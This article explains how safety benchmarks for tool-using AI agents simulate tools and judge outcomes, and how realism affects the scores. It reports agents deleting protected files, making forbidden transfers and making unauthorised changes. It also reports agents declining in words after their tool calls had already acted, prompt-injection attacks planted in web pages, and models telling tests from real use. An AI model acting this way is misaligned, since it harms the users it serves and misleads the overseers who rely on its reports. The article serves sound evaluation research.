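# Realism of simulated environments and outcome checks in safety benchmarks for tool-using AI agents

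## What a safety test of a tool-using agent consists of

Safety benchmarks for tool-using AI agents are standard sets of tests that measure how often an agent does harm while it works on a task. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that acts by calling tools, such as those that search a mailbox, run a command, move money or delete a file. Most benchmark builders simulate the mailbox or bank account, along with the effects of each action, instead of giving the agent access to a real one. They then use a rule, a program, another model or a person to judge whether the run was harmful. The score therefore depends on the simulation and the judgment as well as on the agent.

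*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. In 34 of them, the agent works with real or imitation tools in an isolated setting, usually called a sandbox. Four run real tools inside containers (sealed-off copies of a computer system), one uses a language model to simulate the tool results, and one uses live systems.

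### Why testers look at actions

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called a harness or scaffold, which gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for a structured call, such as `delete_file` with a file name. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. This repeats until the model stops calling tools and writes a closing message. A test of "an agent" is therefore a test of the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

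Much safety testing of language models has covered only text, with a tester sending a harmful request and checking whether the model declines. This check misses dangers that agents add. A filter can block a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but an email can't be recalled once the agent has sent it. An early mistake also changes the files or records that the agent reads next, so errors can compound.

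Models that refuse a harmful request in chat do not reliably refuse it when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of the same harmful requests, once as plain chat and once with tools available. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10 percent (Command R 7B) and 52 percent (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the matching tool run. Some of this difference between chat and tool use may come from wording, since only the tool versions name specific tools. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

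Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and looked for runs in which the model's final message declined the request although its tool calls had already made the forbidden query. They counted 219 such runs even when the instructions told the model to check authorisation before every call. That is about 5 percent of some 4,500 runs, if the runs were split evenly among the study's three sets of instructions. All six models did this, and a tester who read only the final message would have scored all 219 runs as refusals.

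### The parts of a test

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can manage shared folders. An employee tells it to clear out everything older than three years from the accounting team's folder. One of the old files is a supplier contract under a legal hold, which means the company's lawyers have ordered everyone to keep it because it may be needed in a court case. The employee has forgotten about the hold or never knew about it.

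A test built on this situation has eight parts.

| Part | Symbol | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | $x$ | The request to clear old files, with the assistant's standing instructions |
| Policy | $p$ | No one may delete a file under legal hold |
| Initial state | $s_0$ | Four files, three of them old; the contract carries a hold flag |
| Available actions | $A$ | List files, read a file's details, delete a file, write to the user |
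| Transition rule | $T$ | Deleting a file removes it from the folder; listing changes nothing |
| Observation | $o_t$ | The text that comes back, such as a file list or "deleted" |
| Trace | $\tau$ | The record of every call and every result |
| Oracle | $J$ | A check on whether the agent deleted the contract |

Write $\pi$ for the agent. At step $t$ it chooses an action from $A$ on the basis of everything it has seen so far, the environment changes state, and a result comes back:

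$$a_t = \pi(x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = T(s_{t-1}, a_t), \qquad o_t = O(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $O$ is the rule that produces the observation. The closing message to the user counts as the last action, $a_n$. The trace and the verdict are then

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n, o_n), \qquad v = J(p, \tau, s_0, s_n) \in \{\text{safe}, \text{harmful}\}$$

Five of these parts come from *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), which defines a test world by its request, policy, initial state, action set and transition rule. The paper's transition rule is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. A real shared folder is less predictable, because colleagues add and rename files while the agent works.

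$T$ and $O$ need separate symbols because the agent sees only the observation. A faulty simulator can return "deleted" while its own records still contain the file, and the agent will not find out unless it lists the folder again.

Testers also differ in how they write the policy. The legal hold is a prohibition, and anything it does not cover is allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks that uses permissions instead. Each task comes with a list of changes the user has authorised, and any other successful change counts as a violation, apart from a few bookkeeping writes. An agent that kept the contract but renamed it `contract_HOLD.pdf` would fail under this rule. The stricter rule catches more overreach but also flags harmless changes. The paper therefore describes its measure as compliance with authorisation and makes no claim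 about how severe the consequences are.

### A safe run and an unsafe run

In the safe run, the agent lists the folder and receives four names with dates. Three files are more than three years old. The agent reads the details of each, and the third result shows the hold flag on the contract. It deletes the other two, receives "deleted" twice, and writes to the employee that it removed two files and kept the contract because of the hold. The final state $s_n$ contains the contract and the one recent file. The oracle returns "safe" because the contract is still in the folder and the trace shows no deletion of it.

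The unsafe run begins with the same listing. The agent considers only the dates, deletes all three old files, receives "deleted" three times and reports that the folder is clear. Every tool worked and the employee got exactly what they asked for, but the contract is gone, so the oracle returns "harmful".

An oracle that checks only the form of each call could score this case wrongly. Cartagena and Teixeira, like Gupta and colleagues, score an action by the tool's name and arguments, which is enough when the call itself is the offence, such as a request for confidential patient records. But `delete_file` is the right call for two of the old files and the wrong one for the third, and the difference lies in the environment's state. The agent's own report can't replace a check of that state. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent announces "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether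 a reservation exists in the database.

The unsafe run would also pass an ordinary competence test, since all the old files are gone. In a very similar task, where the agent has to clear only the YouTube entries from a browser history, *OSGuard* (2026) keeps the original success check and adds a state check for whether the unrelated entries are still there.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* compares the two checks across eleven models that each ran 201 tasks. Of the runs that met the user's goal, 12.8 percent also contained an unauthorised change. But in 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question, and the goal counts as met whatever the agent does. Without those tasks, the share falls to 4.1 percent, which is the better estimate of how often an agent does the job but also oversteps.

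An agent can also score perfectly on safety by doing nothing. An assistant that declines to touch the folder doesn't delete the contract, but it doesn't clear any of the clutter either. Zhu therefore reports "safe completion", which requires the agent to finish the task and comply with the policy in the same run. Li, Fung and colleagues found that most of their benchmarks, 24 of 40, report safety alone.

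Testers repeat each task because the same model can act differently on a second attempt, and the number of repetitions limits what they can claim about how often it fails. For example, an agent with a 1 percent chance of deleting a protected file during a clean-up will probably pass ten trials. Over a hundred independent clean-ups, the chance that it deletes at least one protected file is about 63 percent.

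### Testing agents and testing judges

Some benchmarks with "agent safety" in their titles never run an agent. They test a judge, usually a language model, by giving it finished traces and comparing its label for each one with the correct label. In the notation above, these benchmarks hold the traces $\tau$ fixed and vary the judge $J$, whereas a benchmark of agents holds the oracle $J$ fixed and varies the agent $\pi$. In the legal hold example, a benchmark of agents measures how often an agent deletes the contract, and a benchmark of judges measures whether a judge that reads the unsafe run notices the deletion.

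In *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of the second kind from 1,000 synthetic traces, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. The near-even split was a design choice and does not indicate how often deployed agents behave unsafely, which they state they do not measure. They measure how hard it is to judge whether a trace is safe. GPT-5.4, the best judge they tried, reached an F1 score of 76.7 percent (F1 combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of unsafe traces it caught). A judge that called every trace unsafe would score about 66 percent on the same set, so GPT-5.4 did only modestly better.

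Li, Fung and colleagues list works of this kind separately from the 40 they count. The results of these works still matter for tests of agents that use a language model as the oracle, because a model that misses unsafe traces makes the agent look safer than it is.

### Why testers simulate

The most obvious reason to simulate the environment is that a test of harmful behaviour must allow the agent to act harmfully. If the contract were real, the unsafe run would destroy evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that production databases, live websites and financial services cannot tolerate the trial and error of an agent in training. The same applies to an agent under test.

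Simulating tools also saves time. Li, Fung and colleagues cite figures of about 15 minutes for ToolEmu, an early benchmark in which GPT-4 makes up the tool results, and about 8 hours for a real sandbox. A tester can therefore cover many more situations in the same time.

Simulation also makes tests repeatable. A comparison of two agents means little if a colleague has tidied the folder between the runs. The tester can reset a simulated folder to $s_0$ before each run, and can also change a single fact in it. Zhu builds each task as a pair of worlds that differ in one such fact, for instance whether an approval exists, and executes the same chosen action in both. In the shared folder example, deleting the contract would be a violation in the world with the hold and good service in the world without it.

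*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, describes a trade-off between realistic and controlled test settings. Realistic settings tend to cost more and carry more risk, while controlled ones are usually less representative of the agent's final performance. An agent that can only read data may be safe to test where it will be used, but one that can delete data is usually tested in a simulation first.

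### Three meanings of "realistic"

People who call a simulated test realistic may have any of three properties in mind.

**Outcome fidelity** is how closely the simulated results and state changes match those of the real system. For example, many file servers block the deletion of a document under legal hold. If the company's server does this and the simulated one does not, the unsafe run ends in a loss that could not have happened, though the agent's attempt is still informative. Careful programming does not guarantee outcome fidelity. A second, separately written evaluator agreed with Zhu's in all 1,200 reference cases, but Zhu takes this only as evidence that the code follows its specification, since no human annotators had checked whether the scenarios were realistic.

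**Indistinguishability** means that the agent cannot tell the test from ordinary use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measures it by showing a model two transcripts, one from a simulated audit and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. An indistinguishable audit would be chosen half the time. Standard audits were chosen between 1 and 14 percent of the time, depending on the model.

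**Representativeness** means that the tasks resemble those the agent will meet in deployment, both in kind and in how often each kind comes up. A test in which every folder contains a protected file may be good at provoking mistakes, but its failure rate doesn't predict how often the agent would fail in an office where one folder in a thousand contains such a file.

A test using the shared folder can have faithful outcomes, a believable setting or representative tasks without the other two. One version uses an exact copy of the company's file server, with its real deletion rules, but the files are named `dummy1` to `dummy4` and a note says the agent must empty the folder within a minute or lose its job. The outcomes are faithful, but the agent has every reason to suspect a test, and no employee writes such notes. In a second version, a language model simulates the server, with believable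 file names and a polite colleague, but permits a deletion that the real server would block. The agent may notice nothing wrong, but the outcome is false, and the task is unrepresentative if the company's assistants only summarise documents and cannot delete files. A third version takes requests from the company's logs, in their true proportions, but its tools return "OK" for everything and go on listing files the agent has just deleted. The tasks are representative, but the outcomes are false and the agent can easily tell that they are.

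Experiments also show this separation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated coding environment in which a language model invents the tool results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that on ordinary coding tasks, models could barely tell the simulated transcripts from real ones. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the same environment presented opportunities to sabotage safety research, the models could identify the simulated transcripts as tests, so it was the tasks that revealed the test. Neither result measures outcome fidelity, because nobody compared the invented tool results with what a real computer would have returned for the same commands.

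*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) studies agents that work in a command-line terminal. It scores each change it makes to an environment on two of these properties separately: whether the condition could arise in practice, and how faithfully the implementation reproduces it. The median scores were 4 and 5, respectively, on a scale of 1 to 5. A language model gave those scores after reading the task and the changed files, so they are an informed opinion about fidelity. Measuring fidelity would require running the same actions on the real system and comparing the results.

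## How programmed environments produce outcomes

When an agent under test calls `delete_file`, the test environment has to determine what happens to the file and what text the agent gets back. A test builder can write fixed replies, program a simulator that tracks state, run real software in a container, or connect the agent to the live service. Some builders use a language model instead, which introduces its own errors. The choice affects the verdict, because an agent that deletes a contract under legal hold can get a different result from each of the first four methods.

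### Canned replies

The simplest tool simulator is a list of fixed replies. When the agent calls `delete_file` with the contract's name, the program looks up the reply for that tool and returns "deleted" without changing anything. In the notation of the first section, the transition rule is $s_t = s_{t-1}$, and the observation depends only on the action.

If the agent lists the folder after deleting the contract to check its work, the canned reply gives the same four names as before, including the contract. The agent may delete the file again, report a fault to the employee or conclude that the folder isn't real. A working file server would not have listed the deleted file, so the agent's behavior from then on is weak evidence of how it would behave in an office. An oracle that looks at the final state also finds the contract still in the folder and returns "safe" for an agent that tried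 to destroy it, so the tester has to judge the agent's calls instead.

Synthetic tools are enough to answer some safety questions. AgentHarm, a 2024 benchmark, consists of openly harmful requests, such as for help with fraud or cybercrime. According to Li and colleagues' survey of 40 benchmarks, it has 110 basic tasks, 104 synthetic tools and a human-written scoring guide for each task. If a user asks for help with a fraud, the agent misbehaves as soon as it tries to help, so the tester doesn't need a working bank to detect it. The tools' replies still need some care, because each task takes two to eight tools and each result has to give the agent what it needs for the next call.

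GPT-4o completed 48 to 55 percent of AgentHarm's harmful tasks without a jailbreak. A task counts as completed when the agent uses synthetic tools to do what the scoring guide lists. A real bank or mail provider might have blocked some of those actions, and the score doesn't measure how many.

### Simulators that keep state

A coded simulator stores the state of the environment and updates it when the agent acts. For example, if the agent calls `delete_file` on a contract in a folder of four files, the program checks that the contract exists, removes its entry and returns "deleted". The next listing shows the other three files. Later tool results stay consistent with the agent's earlier actions, and the benchmark can determine the outcome from the final state.

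A programmed environment produces unrealistic outcomes wherever the programmer left out a rule that the real system enforces, such as a server's rule against deleting documents on hold. A developer who wants to see whether the agent does harm even has a reason to leave that rule out, because with it in place the agent could never delete a contract on hold.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) uses two versions of a simulated bank ledger written in Python. Both limit each transfer to $1,000 and ban splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. In "Soft World", the ledger records a forbidden transfer and lets it through, so this version measures effects. In "Hard World", the ledger blocks the call, so this version measures attempts.

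The shared folder could have the same two versions, one in which the server lets the agent delete the contract and one in which it returns the message "file under legal hold". Only the second would show whether the agent accepts a refusal or tries to get around it, for instance by moving the contract elsewhere and then emptying the folder.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses coded simulation on a larger scale, with 1,072 scenarios and tools built with the help of GPT-5.4. Each tool returns a structured result and updates a record of the simulation's state. In one scenario, the agent helps a building-permit office. According to a summary, a building has passed all its inspections, but in the source records a fire-safety inspection is still pending. A language model playing a user presses the agent to proceed.

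In the run that Jia and colleagues show, the agent reads the source records, which changes nothing. It then prepares a summary that reports no discrepancy, and finally calls a tool that moves the permit to closeout. The simulator sets the flags `state_changed` and `forbidden_tool_called` to true.

The second flag depends on a list of unsafe tools that the builders wrote in advance. A real permit system might have refused to close a permit with an inspection outstanding, but the simulated one allows it because the scenario needs a risky action that works. The run is therefore good evidence that this agent would try to close the permit, but it doesn't do much to show that a real system would have approved an unsafe building. Some of the tools are also unlike anything in a real office. In two of the example runs, one about routing hospital patients and one about releasing software, the agent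 calls a tool named `generated_risky_decision_tool`.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings or unreliable tools. They propose adding tool failures first, then moving selected scenarios to staging copies of real applications (the versions developers use for testing), and finally running monitored tests in real workflows, where a person approves any action that could have serious consequences.

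AgentDojo, another benchmark from 2024, is harder to classify. It tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents that an agent reads, and it has 629 security test cases in areas such as email, banking and travel. Li and colleagues code it as containerised, which they define as running real tools in Docker containers or something equivalent, but their comparison table lists its environment as "Tool-use sim". AgentDojo's scoring checks the state of the environment after the run, which is compatible with both labels. The simulation label is more plausible, because a benchmark can't easily include a real bank's systems. If that label is right, AgentDojo belongs with the coded simulators, and the survey's count of containerised benchmarks falls from four to three.

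### Checking a simulator against the real service

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulated tools that connect agents to personal and workplace applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (an office suite also known as Feishu). They compared some of the simulated tools with the real service.

They began with the real services, using test accounts. Annotators wrote valid calls, ran them and recorded the responses. A language model then altered the calls so that they would fail, by using the wrong type of data, omitting a required field, exceeding a limit or combining values that contradict each other. Wang and colleagues ran these on the live services as well. From the recorded calls and responses, a language model wrote a Python program for each tool, which computes

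$$f: (C, x) \to (C', y)$$

where $C$ is the content of the account before the call, $x$ is the call, $C'$ is the content afterwards and $y$ is the response. This does the work of $T$ and $O$ in one step. Once the program exists, it answers calls without any language model.

Builders record failed calls to the real service because its documentation often omits some of its limits. For example, a file server may refuse to delete documents under legal hold, while its manual explains `delete_file` in two lines without mentioning the exemption. A builder who works only from that manual will write a simulator that deletes a held contract. Trying to delete a held file on the real server would reveal the refusal, which the builder could then copy.

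Comparing the finished simulator with the real service requires both to start from the same data. Suppose a recorded call adds a meeting to a colleague's calendar. If the simulator has no such colleague, it returns an error, even though its logic may be correct. Wang and colleagues therefore worked out what the account must have contained just before each recorded interaction, loaded that content into the simulator and then ran the call. For the shared folder, this would mean loading the four files and the hold flag, sending the deletion and checking whether the simulator refuses it, as the real server did.

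They used 50 real interactions with Lark that covered 14 tools. Half had succeeded and half had failed.

| Simulator | Valid calls it accepted | Invalid calls it refused | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |
| Built from documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |

The simulator built from documentation did little better than chance at matching whether Lark accepted or refused a call. It accepted eight calls that Lark had refused, and in a safety test such errors produce harm that could not have happened in Lark. It also refused 13 calls that Lark had accepted, which can hide harm the agent could have caused. Its replies also matched Lark's wording less closely. On METEOR, which measures how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.32, while the simulator built from recorded calls scored 0.87.

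The 94 percent figure is based on only 50 cases, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 84 to 98 percent. The check also covers only one of the benchmark's 12 personal services. The published figures compare success and wording but not the state afterwards, so a simulator that replied "deleted" but kept the file would still count as agreeing. Errors also add up over a run. If each call independently had a 94 percent chance of matching the real service, all the calls in a ten-call run would match only 54 percent of the time.

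MCP-Persona measures how well agents complete tasks and does not score safety. But its check would work just as well for a safety benchmark, where harmful calls would be the first to include because they determine the score. In the legal-hold test, the builder would learn more from one attempt to delete a held dummy file on the company's server than from 50 ordinary calls.

### Containers and live services

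In a container, the agent deletes the contract with the real shell command `rm`. The file disappears from the disk, and the reply is empty because `rm` prints nothing when it succeeds. The next listing shows the three remaining files. Nobody has to predict these results, and consequences the builder never thought of can also occur, such as a script crashing the next time it looks for the contract.

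A container runs real software but lacks the organisation around it. If the company keeps its legal holds in a separate records system that the tester hasn't installed, `rm` succeeds where the company's server would have blocked it. The company may also have a backup from which its technicians can restore the contract the next morning, while the container has none. The tester also still has to invent the agent's colleagues.

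OpenAgentSafety, which Li and colleagues call the most realistic environment in their survey, has 356 tasks of this kind. Its agents use a real shell, Python, a web browser and a messaging tool inside containers. Shell commands have far too many effects to program each one separately in a simulator, so a container is the natural choice when the agent can run code.

On a live service, the deletion request goes to the company's actual server, which either enforces the hold and keeps the contract or fails to and deletes it. Outcome fidelity is therefore complete for that server on that day, including any outage. Because testers can't risk a real contract, they usually plant a worthless document and put a hold on it. The server's response is still real, but the situation is partly staged.

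Li and colleagues class only one benchmark, WASP, as live. Built by Evtimov and colleagues, it tests whether text planted on web pages can take over a browsing agent. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but agents often lacked the skill to finish what the attacker wanted, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence".

### When the tools fail

Programmed tools usually respond immediately and in the right format, while real ones sometimes time out, reject a password or change their parameters without notice. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan et al., 2026) measured how much such problems affect agents' competence. The study altered 199 short tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, each tied to a bug report or a published finding. It then tested 21 models, nearly all open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

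Six of the alterations concern tool behaviour. The test program intercepts the model's first tool call and returns an error instead of the result, such as "Tool execution timed out" or a notice that access is denied. The model then gets another turn, which Zhou and colleagues score. Accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini, the only closed model in the group, dropped from 71 to about 43 percent. Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy, since Qwen3-32B dropped 38 points and Qwen3-8B dropped 29.

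Misleading information about the tools lowered accuracy even more, by about 40 points when the list included a second, similar tool and the names or descriptions pointed to the wrong one. Typing errors and rewording lowered it by less than 5 points. A simulator with a short, unambiguous list of tools therefore removes a larger source of error than one whose users never mistype.

Every altered run contains a fault, so these figures measure how much accuracy drops when a fault occurs. If only one call in a hundred failed, a 30-point loss on those calls would lower overall accuracy on these one-call tasks by 0.3 points. The loss would be larger on long tasks, where a fault is more likely to occur, but Zhou and colleagues did not test those.

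It is less clear how tool failures affect safety, because the benchmark scores accuracy. The errors of one small model suggest that they could make an agent either safer or less safe. In 47 percent of its 808 failures after a tool error, the model made no further call. In the rest it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments. In the shared folder, an agent that stops after an error leaves every file where it was, but one that tries again with a slightly different name may delete the wrong file.

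The scoring also gives full credit to a model that retries with the correct tool even when the error was a denial of access, which a safety test might penalise. If the server has refused a deletion because of a legal hold, the safe response is to stop and tell the employee. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the small model on altered tasks. By their percentages, its failures through giving up fell from 380 to about 240, while its wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. It was more competent overall, but nobody checked whether it had also become more willing to try to get around a refusal.

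### Whether fidelity changes measured safety

Li and colleagues claim that benchmarks with more realistic environments consistently report more unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones that test similar risks. They warn that the field may therefore be too optimistic, because they classify only five of their 40 benchmarks as containerised or live.

The counts are rough. The survey labels nearly all the other benchmarks "sandboxed", including AgentHarm, which uses synthetic tools, a benchmark that runs on Android emulators, and another whose environment the survey lists as real tool servers. The label doesn't separate canned replies from simulators that keep state, although the legal-hold example has a different outcome in each.

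For the claim itself, Li and colleagues compare OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu, the benchmark in which GPT-4 makes up the tool results.

| | ToolEmu | OpenAgentSafety |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2025 |
| Test material | 144 cases | 356 multi-turn tasks |
| Tools | 311 simulated tools | 5 real tools, including a shell and a browser |
| Oracle | Language model | Rules and a language model |
| Unsafe rate | 23.9% | 50–86% |
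| What the rate describes | The safest agent tested | Tasks classed as "safety-vulnerable", with harmless requests |

The two figures measure different things. The 23.9 percent is for ToolEmu's best agent, so it should be compared with the lowest OpenAgentSafety figure, which makes the gap 26 points instead of 62. The higher figure is a share of the safety-vulnerable tasks only, and a rate over all 356 tasks could be lower. The benchmarks also appeared two years apart and tested different generations of models. In the survey's coding, the benchmarks differ on four of six axes, including how much freedom the agent has. An agent with a shell can do damage in many more ways than one with a fixed set of tools.

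Human reviewers confirmed only 68.8 percent of the failures that ToolEmu found, so its true failure rate is probably lower than 23.9 percent. This correction supports the claim. The two benchmarks' rates do differ, but the comparison does not show that the difference is due to fidelity.

Other results in the survey don't follow the pattern. Agent-SafetyBench runs in simulated environments, and its 16 agents behaved safely in only 30.4 percent of cases on average, a result as alarming as OpenAgentSafety's. ODCV-Bench is containerised, and Li and colleagues give rates for it from 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67 percent for Grok 4.20. In Jia and colleagues' simulated scenarios, 12 agents averaged 47.1 percent, with two Claude models below 10 percent and Llama-3.3-70B above 80. Agents on a single benchmark thus differ by more than the gap that Li and colleagues attribute to fidelity.

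The survey by Li and colleagues contains a better comparison, though they don't use it for this purpose. They ran the same 12 models on two prompt-injection benchmarks: InjecAgent, which they code as sandboxed, and AgentDojo, which they code as containerised. The attacks never succeeded against ten of the models on InjecAgent, but succeeded between 40 and 100 percent of the time on AgentDojo. The environment coded as more realistic produced far more unsafe behaviour, even though the models and the type of risk were the same.

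Two problems weaken this evidence. First, AgentDojo is probably a coded simulator, in which case both benchmarks are simulations and the large difference between their results arose without real tools. Second, the AgentDojo scores are strange. Every attack succeeded against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Grok 4.20, the worst model on AgentHarm, scored as the safest. Li and colleagues computed the attack rate as one minus a security score. If they read that score in the wrong direction, a model that resisted every attack would appear to have resisted none. They point out that the rankings agree across AgentDojo's workspaces, but reversed scores would agree just as well. Someone should check the direction of the score before using these numbers.

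Yu and colleagues come closer to a controlled experiment. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests and the same $1,000 limit, once as plain chat and once with the transfer tool. In chat, Llama never broke the rules in what it wrote. With the tool, it attempted or made forbidden transfers in 63 percent of plain requests and in 85 percent of those that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral went from 0 percent on plain requests to 76 percent on the internal adjustments. (The abstract credits both models with perfect compliance in chat, but Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18 percent of cases.)

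Because the prompts and rules stay the same, the experiment isolates the effect of adding a tool. The result agrees with that of Gupta and colleagues. But the headline difference between 0 and 85 percent is partly true by definition, since a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer. The fairer comparison for Llama is that it always refused in words without the tool, but often broke the same rule once it had the tool. Both models are also old now, and the experiment covers only one task.

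The experiment does not isolate the effect of fidelity, because the ledger is the same Python simulation whenever the tool is present. Even the difference between its two versions is hard to interpret. On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82 percent of Hard World runs, but forbidden transfers went through in only 41 percent of Soft World runs. Soft World has no enforcement, so every attempt there should have succeeded, which does not fit Yu and colleagues' conclusion that enforcement suppressed about half of the unsafe attempts. They also set the models to choose their most likely output every time, so the same request should have led to the same first call in both versions. In their printed example, however, the agent splits $2,000 into two transfers in Soft World and tries to send the whole sum at once in Hard World, so something besides enforcement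 must have differed between the runs.

Greater fidelity could raise or lower the amount of harm an agent does. A real server may block a deletion that a simulator allows, so fewer contracts are lost, and an agent that gives up after a timeout does less harm than one whose tools always work. But a real shell offers routes to harm that no programmer thought of, and an agent that would get lost in a crude simulation may be able to finish the job with working software. The net effect probably depends on the task and the agent's skill.

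To measure whether simulated tools make agents look safer, a tester would run the same agent on the same tasks with simulated and with real tools. RAS-Eval, a 2025 security benchmark with 80 basic test cases and 75 tools, supports both. Li and colleagues report that attacks on it succeeded 73.4 percent of the time on average, but they do not give separate rates for simulated and real tools. Those rates would be most useful if attempted and completed harm were reported separately, because a server that enforces a legal hold can stop an agent from deleting a contract without making the agent any safer.

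## Language models that stand in for tools and users

A coded simulator needs a program for every tool, but a language model can answer calls to a tool from only a description of what the tool does. Testers also use language models to play the people an agent deals with, such as the employee who asks for the clean-up. Using language models saves a lot of work, but they make mistakes that a program would not.

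### How a model answers a tool call

Suppose a language model simulates the company's file server. When the agent calls `delete_file` with the contract's name, the test program sends the model a prompt containing the tool's description, the agent's call and some account of the situation. The model writes a likely server response, such as "deleted", which the test program passes to the agent as the tool result. The agent then chooses its next call. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated coding environment and a tool simulator built by OpenAI both work this way.

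In the simplest version, the only record of the environment's state is the history of earlier calls and results. Nothing stores a folder's contents separately, so at every call the simulating model has to infer from the history which files remain. If the agent deleted a file twenty calls ago, the next listing has to leave it out.

A more careful version stores the state separately. The model receives the state before the call, $s_{t-1}$, and the call $a_t$, sometimes with the tool's code $c_t$. It returns a reply and a list of changes, and an ordinary program applies the changes to the stored state:

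$$(\hat{o}_t, \hat{\Delta}_t) = f(s_{t-1}, a_t, c_t), \qquad \hat{s}_t = \text{Apply}(s_{t-1}, \hat{\Delta}_t)$$

The hats mark the model's predictions, which may differ from what the real tool would have done. For the contract, $\hat{o}_t$ might be "deleted" and $\hat{\Delta}_t$ a single instruction to remove the contract's entry. Storing the state keeps earlier changes from being lost, but if the model leaves a change out of $\hat{\Delta}_t$, the stored state is wrong from then on.

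### Typical faults

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, give examples of what goes wrong even when the model has both the state and the code.

A language model that simulates a tool can invent records. In one case, an agent asked for an analysis of one Japanese stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2, playing the tool, replied that it had analysed two stocks, and it also added a complete analysis of Sony to the state. In the shared folder, an invented record could be a fifth file, or a note from the lawyers that lifts the hold.

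Models also contradict the information in their prompts. When an agent tried to mark a task as completed, DeepSeek rejected the call, saying the task was already complete, although the state in its prompt listed it as in progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected the same call, citing an unfinished dependency that did not exist, and MiniMax-M2.7 said the task did not exist.

These refusals are hard to spot because they are plausible. In another case, an agent submitted three valid wildlife sightings and four of the models rejected them all. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, though they were more than eleven days apart. The other three rejected them because of their latitudes, which were ordinary.

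A simulator can also fail to keep changes, so that a deleted contract reappears in the next listing. If the agent searches for permission to lift the hold, the real server finds nothing, but a model may invent the permission to give a useful answer. A model given only the tool's description may also delete a contract that the real server would protect, so the test shows a risk that the real tool does not present. Li and colleagues list the lack of any mechanism for enforcing safety as a weakness of these simulators. Tuning a simulator to look real to the agent doesn't remove any of these faults.

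Like a coded simulator, a language model standing in for a tool can hide harm by wrongly refusing an action, or create harm by leaving out a rule that would have blocked it. It is worse for the tester if the model invents a permission, because a deletion that should count as a violation then looks authorised.

### ToolEmu and its false alarms

ToolEmu introduced this kind of simulator to agent safety testing in 2023. It covered 36 sets of tools and nine categories of risk, according to the survey by Li and colleagues. Human reviewers confirmed 68.8 percent of the failures ToolEmu found.

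The other 31.2 percent is the share of false alarms among the flagged cases, which the survey mistakenly calls a "false positive rate". A false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that a test wrongly flags, so calculating it requires the number of harmless runs. Suppose a test flags 100 of 400 runs, 31 of those flags are wrong, and the test misses no harmful runs. Then 331 runs were harmless, and the false positive rate is 31 out of 331, or about 9 percent.

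Neither number covers harm that the simulation hid. If the simulator returns a refusal that the real tool wouldn't and the agent gives up, nothing gets flagged for the reviewers to check. The survey also doesn't separate false alarms caused by an unrealistic tool result from those caused by a bad judgment of a realistic one.

### Checking single steps against real code

Reviewers can judge whether a tool result is plausible, but measuring accuracy requires a correct answer for every call. Liu and colleagues got these answers by running code. They had GPT-4o-mini act for up to 30 steps in each of 191 programmed environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds, and recorded the reply to every call and the state before and after it. They then chose 400 calls from 167 of the environments.

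Each model under test received the tool's code, the call and the state before the call. It had to predict the tool's reply and list the changes to the state. A program applied those changes and compared the result with the recorded state, and a single wrong field counted as a failure. Every case began from the correct state, so a mistake in one case could not affect the next.

They tested seven models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5.

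| Changes the call makes | Cases | Cases with the state exactly right (worst to best model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |
| All cases | 400 | 32.5–42.3% |

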